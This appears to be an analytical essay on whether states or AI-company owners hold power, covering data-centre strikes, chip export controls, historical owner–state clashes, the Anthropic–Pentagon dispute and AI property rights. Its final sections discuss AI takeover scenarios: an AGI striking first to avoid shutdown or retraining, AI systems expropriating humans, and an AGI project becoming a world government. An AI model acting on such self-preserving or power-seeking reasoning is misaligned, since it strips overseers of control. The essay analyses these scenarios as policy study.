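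Governments can also use force directly. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. It was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon had divided its Emirati operation among three sites so it could survive the loss of one, but the attack disabled two. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing app reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they chose the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military, which Amazon would neither confirm nor deny.

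More than six months later, Amazon had restored just five services at each of its damaged locations, and over 130 were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The water used to put out the fires caused some of the damage. The Emirati government, which is usually strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad. Amazon admitted in September that it could not recover data that customers in Bahrain had not already moved.

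The strikes also affected what companies planned to build. The Emirates had announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus with OpenAI as its first tenant, but OpenAI had not signed a lease by September. Officials considered spreading the campus across the country or putting data centres underground. Yet work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf continued without a general stoppage, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that helped Iran's enemies.

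By Weber's definitions, Iran had power over the data centres it hit, because it put them out of action despite resistance. It did not gain domination over anyone, because its demand for obedience has mostly failed. It also never gained the use of any chips. An attacker can use drones to deprive an enemy of compute far more easily than to gain control of it.

The episode made the owners look both weak and strong. Amazon could not defend its buildings and depended on the air defences of its hosts, who faced more than 2,800 drones and missiles. But it could send its customers to Europe or the United States, while the Emirates could not move. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington for treating investment in these sites as a test of loyalty and then using them for military work. On that view, a company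 that sells computing to an army also makes its civilian customers' data a target.

Ukraine did something similar in October 2026, when its drones hit five Russian data centres within eleven days: three belonging to the internet company Yandex, one belonging to the bank Sberbank and one serving the social network VKontakte, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). One of them housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Some courts postponed hearings because they could not open their databases. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving work to other sites, but replacing the machines will be harder because Russia has to import most of them and is under sanctions.

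Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, explains in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. A site that runs an army's AI might meet both conditions, and more sites probably will as armies rent more of their computing from companies.

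### Commanding the owners or serving them

A Weberian can read all this as states giving orders. ASML and TSMC gave up Chinese customers, Nvidia never got permission to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, and 600,000 of its older chips ended up in a warehouse. A Marxist can reply that Nvidia got the rules changed twice, in July and December 2025, and that the government's main demand in return was a share of the money. The November rule also favours American owners, giving Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It requires licences for advanced chips going to these countries but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

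Governments have kept controls on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite lobbying by chip makers. This supports the Weberian reading less than it seems to, because the owners disagree among themselves. Nvidia wanted looser controls, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, publicly asked for tighter ones, so a government that refuses Nvidia may be pleasing Anthropic. Poulantzas would also have expected the state to overrule one firm for the good of the rest.

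A control that nearly all the large owners opposed would be a better test. The AI Diffusion Rule came fairly close: Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft criticised it, though Anthropic supported it. The US government dropped the rule before it took effect. Allied governments had also objected, so the owners' opposition does not fully explain the decision, but the rule's withdrawal is the best single piece of evidence for the Marxist account.

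The strongest evidence on the other side would be a costly order that a government did not take back. The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China has lasted since 2019, while the American order that cost Nvidia $4.5 billion lasted three months. The American government seems to command foreign owners more reliably than American ones, perhaps because ASML's and TSMC's managers have less influence over American politicians than Nvidia's do.

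The Marxist reading would also be stronger if an owner openly defied an export control and went unpunished. No major chip maker is known to have done so. Nvidia lobbied, redesigned its products and sold to third countries, which suggests that it considered the rules binding.

Huang's departure offers another clue to whether Nvidia's influence came from its wealth or from his friendship with the president. He left Nvidia's top job in November after a personal scandal, and the remote-access rule came out within days. Nvidia was no poorer than before, so a sudden loss of influence would suggest that it had depended on the friendship. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the permission to sell the H200 as a sign of how close the two men were. But officials had been preparing the rule for a long time, so the timing may be a coincidence.

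No government has yet had to keep strict controls on AI chips through a slump. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for every chip it could make. An owner that can replace lost customers has little reason to fight hard over them. If demand falls, Nvidia will have more to lose from the controls, and a government worried about growth will have more reason to listen to its objections.

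## Who prevails when owners and states clash

Nvidia and Washington have mostly bargained, which makes it hard to tell who would win a fight. The occasional open clashes between owners and governments bear on the last of the four meanings of "primary", victory in open conflict. Of four well-known cases from before the present AI boom, owners came out ahead in two and governments in two.

### France 1983 and the American steel mills

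François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 and soon had a large Socialist majority in parliament. His government raised the minimum wage, shortened the working week, and in 1982 nationalised five large industrial groups and most of the big banks still in private hands. The constitutional court made the government pay more compensation than it had planned, but the owners could not stop the nationalisations.

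People who held francs, rather than factory owners, defeated Mitterrand. The rich moved money abroad despite exchange controls. Importers paid their foreign bills early, and exporters were slow to bring their earnings home. The government devalued the franc in October 1981 and again in June 1982. By March 1983 the country's foreign reserves were running out, and Mitterrand had to choose between cutting spending and leaving the European Monetary System, which tied the franc to the German mark. Treasury officials warned ministers that outside the system the franc would fall much further and interest rates would soar. Mitterrand stayed in, devalued a third time, raised taxes and cut spending.

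Owners won here by moving their money out of francs, much as Block's account of business confidence predicts, though without the coup. The government could nationalise the banks, but it could not control thousands of separate decisions to hold marks. Still, the case is weaker evidence of class power than it looks, because ordinary shoppers also drained the reserves by spending their higher wages on German and Japanese goods while the rest of Europe was in recession. Mitterrand could also have let the franc float, but he chose to stay in the European Monetary System.

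The American steel companies, by contrast, won in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a planned strike, arguing that troops would run short of weapons. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president the power to do this. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

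Neither the companies nor the judges had soldiers. Truman gave the mills back because he accepted that a court could order him to, so a Weberian can describe the outcome as one part of the state overruling another. A Marxist will answer that such courts exist to protect property. But the majority accepted that Congress could have authorised the seizure, so the owners' safety depended on Congress, which had considered and rejected such a power in 1947.

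### Yukos and Ant Group

On 25 October 2003, armed agents of the Russian security service boarded Mikhail Khodorkovsky's jet at a Siberian airport and arrested him. He was Russia's richest man and the main owner of Yukos, which pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He had been giving money to opposition parties. The tax authorities then presented Yukos with claims of more than $20 billion, and in December 2004 the state auctioned off its main production company. The winning bidder was an unknown firm registered that month in a provincial town, and the state oil company Rosneft bought it within days.

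Yukos tried to block the sale by cutting off finance, the owners' usual tactic. It filed for bankruptcy in Houston, where a judge temporarily barred Western banks from financing a bid by the state gas company, Gazprom. The banks pulled out and Gazprom did not bid, but the government found another buyer. Foreign investors could complicate the seizure but not prevent it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

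The Kremlin won by arresting Yukos's main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and then using tax claims to take the company, in courts that would not rule against the government. If Truman had controlled the Supreme Court in the same way, he would have kept the steel mills he seized in 1952. Russia could also withstand scaring investors because oil prices were rising and its economy grew by about 7% in 2004.

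China's government needed no armed agents to halt the share sale of Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale up to then. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, accused China's banks of thinking like pawnshops and its regulators of holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

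Ant then had to reorganise its business under closer supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. Ant bought back some of its shares that summer at a valuation of about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the speech.

The government had power over Ant because Ant needed its permission to list, lend and process payments. Regulators also had a legitimate reason to act, since Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while leaving nearly all the risk to banks. Ma kept most of his fortune, and no one charged him with a crime. When private investment later weakened, officials tried to win entrepreneurs back, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at a meeting with Xi Jinping. A Marxist can fairly cite this as evidence that the state depends on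 private investment, though Ma did not regain control of Ant.

The owners' wealth explains little in these four cases. Khodorkovsky and Ma were far richer than any steel executive. It mattered more whether the government needed money that investors could move abroad, and whether a court could stop the government.

### When governments take over oil companies

A different choice of four cases could support a different conclusion. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin (2011) studied one kind of clash systematically. They compiled nationalisations of oil companies worldwide between 1960 and 2006 and examined in which countries and years they happened.

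They began with a model of a government and a foreign company that runs its oil fields more efficiently than the government could. Seizing the fields is wasteful, so it seems that a sensible government would never do it. A simplified example shows why it might. Suppose the company pays 60 a year in tax, while the government would earn only 50 a year by running the fields itself once the company's engineers had gone home. If the government values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the lost 10 a year from next year onwards is worth

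10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

Seizure also gives the government the profit the company would have kept in the first year. In an ordinary year that profit is 40, less than the loss, so the government leaves the company alone. If a sharp rise in the oil price lifts the profit to 120, the gain exceeds the loss, because the gain depends on today's price while the long-run loss depends on the average price. The company could prevent seizure by handing over a little more than 30 of its windfall, but a contract signed when oil was cheap may not provide for that payment.

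As the model predicted, governments nationalised oil companies more often when oil prices were high and when weak political institutions placed few checks on rulers. Both results held with fixed effects, the method Haber and Menaldo used, so the same country was more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high than when they were low.

Bolivia is a typical case from the end of the period. On 1 May 2006, with energy prices high, President Evo Morales sent soldiers to the country's gas fields and gave the foreign companies six months to sign new contracts. They signed, and sending soldiers had got the state a much larger share of the revenue. The government still wanted the companies' engineers, so the companies went on running the fields.

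Other research finds something similar on the owners' side. Stephen Kobrin's count of expropriations across all industries in developing countries peaked at 83 in 1975 and had fallen to 17 by 1979. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 and found that expropriations had almost ceased. In the 1980s many of these governments were deep in debt and badly needed foreign capital. Daniela Campello's *The Politics of Market Discipline in Latin America* (2015) found that left-wing presidents were more likely to drop their programmes when foreign currency was scarce, and had more freedom when commodity prices were high and borrowing was cheap. Conditions were unfavourable for Mitterrand's programme in the year he took office, but favourable for Vladimir Putin when he moved against Yukos.

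These studies support neither theory in its general form. They suggest that governments can defy owners when they have another source of income and face little restraint from courts. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin counted seizures that took place, but a government that expects to lose will seldom try. Their results are therefore better evidence of when states seize companies than of who would win if every state tried. Most of the companies were also foreign, so they had no votes and fewer allies in parliament than a domestic owner has.

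If AI companies resemble oil companies in this respect, they will be in most danger when their profits are highest. But a government would lose much more by driving away AI engineers than by driving away drillers, because an AI model that nobody improves may be out of date within months, while an oil field keeps producing for years under mediocre management. The long-run loss, which was 90 in the example, would therefore be larger and might outweigh even an enormous windfall.

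### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The clearest clash so far between an AI company and its own government began as a disagreement about a contract. Judge Rita Lin recounts its history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. By then Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

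That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so "lawful" was too weak a safeguard. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

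The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that no supplier should add conditions of its own. According to Michael's later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Officers understandably disliked the idea of phoning a company in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

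The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told him that no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. or thereabouts on the 27th to give way.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
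- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.
- On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with either the designation or the Defense Production Act. The designation treats a company as a danger to national security. The act, passed in 1950, lets the government require companies to put defence orders first. Hegseth suggested he could use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the company was essential to national security. Lin found it hard to believe that the same company could be both essential and a danger. Hegseth never used the act, and no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a developer to change its terms.

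### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over one designation and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the other.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI while the United States was at war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they nevertheless accepted that Anthropic would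 probably suffer some irreparable harm, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. Any new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it is installed. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. The only basis Lin saw for this suspicion was that the company had criticised the government in public. She ruled that the measures punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government also conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

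Lin did not side with Anthropic on everything. Anthropic's lawyers had cited the steel case to argue that the president had no power to order every agency to drop the company's products. Lin rejected that claim because they had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. She also said that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Much of the difference from Lin's ruling comes down to a few words:

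| | Lin's case | D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

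Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. National Law Review notes that he accepted Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent, because the law before her was narrower. It also points out that, under his reading, a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay might count as a supply-chain risk too.

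The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, so the wording doesn't explain everything. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated its advocacy for years. They were reviewing partly different acts. Lin's case centred on the furious posts of 27 February, with their ban on all contractors, while Katsas was reviewing a narrower procurement decision.

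Katsas gave practical reasons for siding with the Pentagon, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over its use in an operation abroad. In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had given these incidents less weight. She described one in which a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, makes the general argument well in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company is free to criticise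 the government and turn down its business, but an army has trouble planning around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a product the army depends on.

Henderson replied that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign enemies, not to deal with an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

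Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, if possible by the full court. The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had announced no decision by late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

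### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly during these events, from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The first-quarter figure below is the $16.3 billion reported for the half-year minus second-quarter revenue. The third-quarter figure is from Bloomberg, as cited in thezvi's newsletter *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

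| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | Ban announced, then partly suspended |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | One designation in force |
| July–September | $16.8 billion | Lin's final ruling, then the D.C. Circuit's |

At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $200 million, the full value of its Pentagon agreement, in less than two days. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had before, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

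The government could still hurt Anthropic. Lin's order had suspended the broadest measures within a month, and she thought the company's growth after that date was little evidence of what they would have done. Before the order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. That was its own estimate, made for a lawsuit, but a loss that size would have been serious for a company that earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter.

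The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Hegseth's post. Yet OpenAI claims to have kept very similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said that its defence contracts permit no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei had told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got what it wanted from a less demanding supplier. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon could accept the limits and objected mainly to Anthropic's insisting on them in public, which is close to what Lin concluded.

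### Who won?

A Weberian can make a good case for the state. Anthropic did not get its terms, and it lost the military work. The government could also give orders that no customer could. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for all its customers to be sure of complying. The models came back after the department lifted the restrictions. An official had very quickly done what the managers in the opening puzzle threaten to do. Anthropic's main defence was a judge, who is also part of the state, rather than its money.

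The Marxist case rests on what happened after the threats. Anthropic refused its government in wartime, and its investors and commercial customers stayed. The president had promised to use the full power of his office against the company, but within two months senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Other owners also took Anthropic's side in court, where trade associations representing much of the technology industry told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. This is roughly how Poulantzas would expect capital to behave when a government goes too far with one firm.

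But competition among the owners helped Hegseth more than the designation did. He could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold comparable models. If all four companies had refused the same two uses, he would have had to give way, do without the best models or try to compel the companies.

Each side kept what it cared about most. Anthropic kept its two limits and nearly all its income, and the Pentagon kept its freedom from a supplier's conditions. In Weber's terms, the state had enough power to shut Anthropic out but did not dominate it, because the company never obeyed the order to drop its limits. Anthropic did not dominate the Pentagon either, because it could refuse to sell but had no control over the copies of Claude the military already had.

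That last fact limits what the case can show about the puzzle, in which the managers can switch off a model that the whole country needs. Anthropic had no such switch, and the country had other models. The state excluded a supplier but never sent anyone to seize the weights or ordered Anthropic's engineers to retrain Claude. Both sides also fought through the courts and mostly obeyed them. Lin's ruling would have had little effect in Khodorkovsky's Russia. Using the Defense Production Act would have been a more revealing test, because the government would have had to make unwilling people do skilled work, but Hegseth chose the easier course of excluding the company.

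The dispute hardly affected how the government dealt with the industry as a whole. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

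A Marxist could cite the accord as an excellent example of a government leaving owners to regulate themselves. A Weberian would look at the powers Trump kept. The accord did not lift the designation, and on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go beyond the two in the court record. The Pentagon was still excluding Claude, even though Anthropic had by then promised the president that it would admit auditors.

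## Whether ownership on paper would still mean control

Anthropic owned Claude throughout its dispute with the Pentagon, but it could not switch off or alter the copies already running on military systems. In Cohen's terms, it had legal rights over those copies but not effective power over them. Owners who lose effective power over their property can usually call the police, whose job is to restore it.

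That remedy depends on different people doing the producing and the enforcing. If the same AI systems ran the factories and guarded them, whoever the systems obeyed would control both production and enforcement, and a title deed would matter only if the systems acted on it. Some writers expect property to last even then, because everyone gains from it. Others expect it to give way to force, to survive but matter less, or to become irrelevant once one AI project is far ahead of the rest.

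### Why AI systems might respect property

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems that earned wages and held savings would have the same worry. Even a system that did not like people and wanted only paperclips might prefer to work and buy its paperclips, because revolt is risky.

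Assadi's main evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and industry after 1917. He says in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80%. But Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, and more selective seizures have done much less damage. When the United States freed its slaves in 1865 without compensating the slaveholders, it wiped out some $3 billion of what the law had treated as property, yet investors went on buying American railway shares. People do not fear being next if they can see a clear difference between themselves and those who lost their property.

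Assadi's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems might respect everyone's property except that of people who no longer produce anything. Assadi replied that each generation of AI would expect to become obsolete, so none would want a rule that let others rob the idle. This argument fails if old systems can upgrade themselves and people cannot. Filan thought that likely, since engineers can inspect and modify an AI system far more easily than a brain.

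Owners would also lose a great deal at the start under the proposal. Assadi accepts that a system that can own things and refuse work cannot itself be property, so owners would have to give up their AI systems to keep their land, data centres and shares. He counts this partly as an advantage, because companies could recover their training costs only from systems that wanted to repay them, which would give them a commercial reason to build systems with the goals they intended.

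The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have rights, but they base their case on trade rather than on the fear of being next. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. Under present law, a company will shut down or retrain an AGI whose goals differ from its own. The AGI therefore has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does.

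A simple example shows how trade could help. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open war is worth 1 to each side. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose trade raises the value of peace to 10. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If trade adds less than 2 to the value of peace, attacking is still the better choice whatever the other side does.

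Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as companies can. They put their hope in a very large number of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A single peace treaty would not work, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Rights would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could punish them. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do less, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

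All this requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AI does every job better, because of comparative advantage. If an AI system earns $1,000 an hour from research, it gains by paying someone $100 to inspect a pump, even if it could do the inspection itself in an hour. This holds only while the system's time is scarce. If another copy costs $5 an hour to run, the system will never pay the person more than $5. A reader of the online post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards work whose productivity grows slowly. That would help people only if AI remained slow at some kinds of work.

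Assadi's argument does not require people to work, since he imagines them living on rents and dividends. But that means it depends only on the fear of being next.

### When the stronger party wants everything

Some writers speculate that today's shares in AI companies will one day be worth whole galaxies. *Dos Capital*, an online essay, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about the "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that human property rights would last that long. Those rights depend on someone enforcing them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that within a country the government protects property and enforces contracts, and that without such an authority there is only a war of all against all.

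The Aztec empire is a common example of wealth without enough force to defend it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and by August 1521 he had taken the capital and much of its gold. He won with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. The Spanish crown later confirmed many native nobles in their lands, and Assadi cites the conquistadors as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. But the Spanish had a good reason to leave the inhabitants something, because they needed them to farm and mine. AI systems that could do this work themselves would not have that reason.

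The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. By 1830 they had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the laws of Georgia had no force in their territory. Georgia distributed their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army marched most of the Cherokees west. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and he argues that the removal did Americans serious harm because other tribes stopped trusting their promises. He may be right that it was a mistake, but it did not lead white Georgians to conclude that their own farms were at risk. The Cherokees had joined a shared legal order, as he recommends for AI systems and people, and it did not save them.

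Assadi thinks people would be in most danger if they suddenly met a separate and far more powerful society of AI systems, as the Aboriginal Tasmanians met British settlers. He expects a gentler outcome if many kinds of AI gradually join human organisations. He points out that Amazon is much more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his stand. But the police would stop Amazon if it tried, and Amazon does not command them. If one company's AI also did the policing, the ice-cream seller would depend on that company's restraint.

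### Landlords in an industrial country

Owners could also keep all their property and still lose their position. The online essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners had most of the wealth and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and most of the growth came from new firms that a cautious investor would have missed. A landlord also could not tell how much profit a factory on his land would make, so he could not set a rent that captured it all.

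The essay argues that owners cannot keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the new wealth, because even a 1% leak to newcomers compounds. This is true in the very long run, but the size of the leak matters a great deal. Suppose that people own all the capital at first, total capital doubles each period, and everyone reinvests their profits. Suppose also that AI systems keep a fixed fraction of the profit on human-owned capital and all the profit on their own.

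| AI systems' cut of the profit on human-owned capital | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times as large |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times as large |

In the second case people are 58 times as rich but own almost nothing in relative terms. The essay predicts roughly this outcome, in which most people would live much better than today while control of the economy passed to AI systems.

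The aristocracy's decline was slower than the comparison suggests. Most of the richest people in Britain were still landowners around 1870, a century after the first factories, and the Duke of Westminster still owns a valuable part of central London. One commenter on the essay said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the rest. Politics also contributed to the decline. Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto in 1911, and the state helped Irish tenants buy out their landlords.

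AI systems cannot own anything under present law, so any wealth that current owners lose goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies. Assadi's reform would allow AI systems to keep that wealth. The reform, which he proposes as protection against violent expropriation, might therefore speed up peaceful expropriation.

The essay's final reason for doubt is that shareholders have little control over managers, who know the business better and care more about it. AI managers would also think faster and be harder to follow. One commenter answered that this problem disappears if developers learn to make AI systems reliably loyal, and compared the result to a history in which industrialists and their workers were all devoted to enriching the aristocracy. On that view, what happens to owners depends less on property law than on whether the systems are loyal to them.

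### The first project to build AGI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, considers a case in which property would hardly matter. A project builds AGI and must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board would become an unelected world government, because it would control systems so far ahead of everyone else's that it could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop rival projects.

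Such a board would hold both the means of production and organised force, as a feudal baron did on a smaller scale. Marxists and Weberians would therefore agree in practice about who was in charge.

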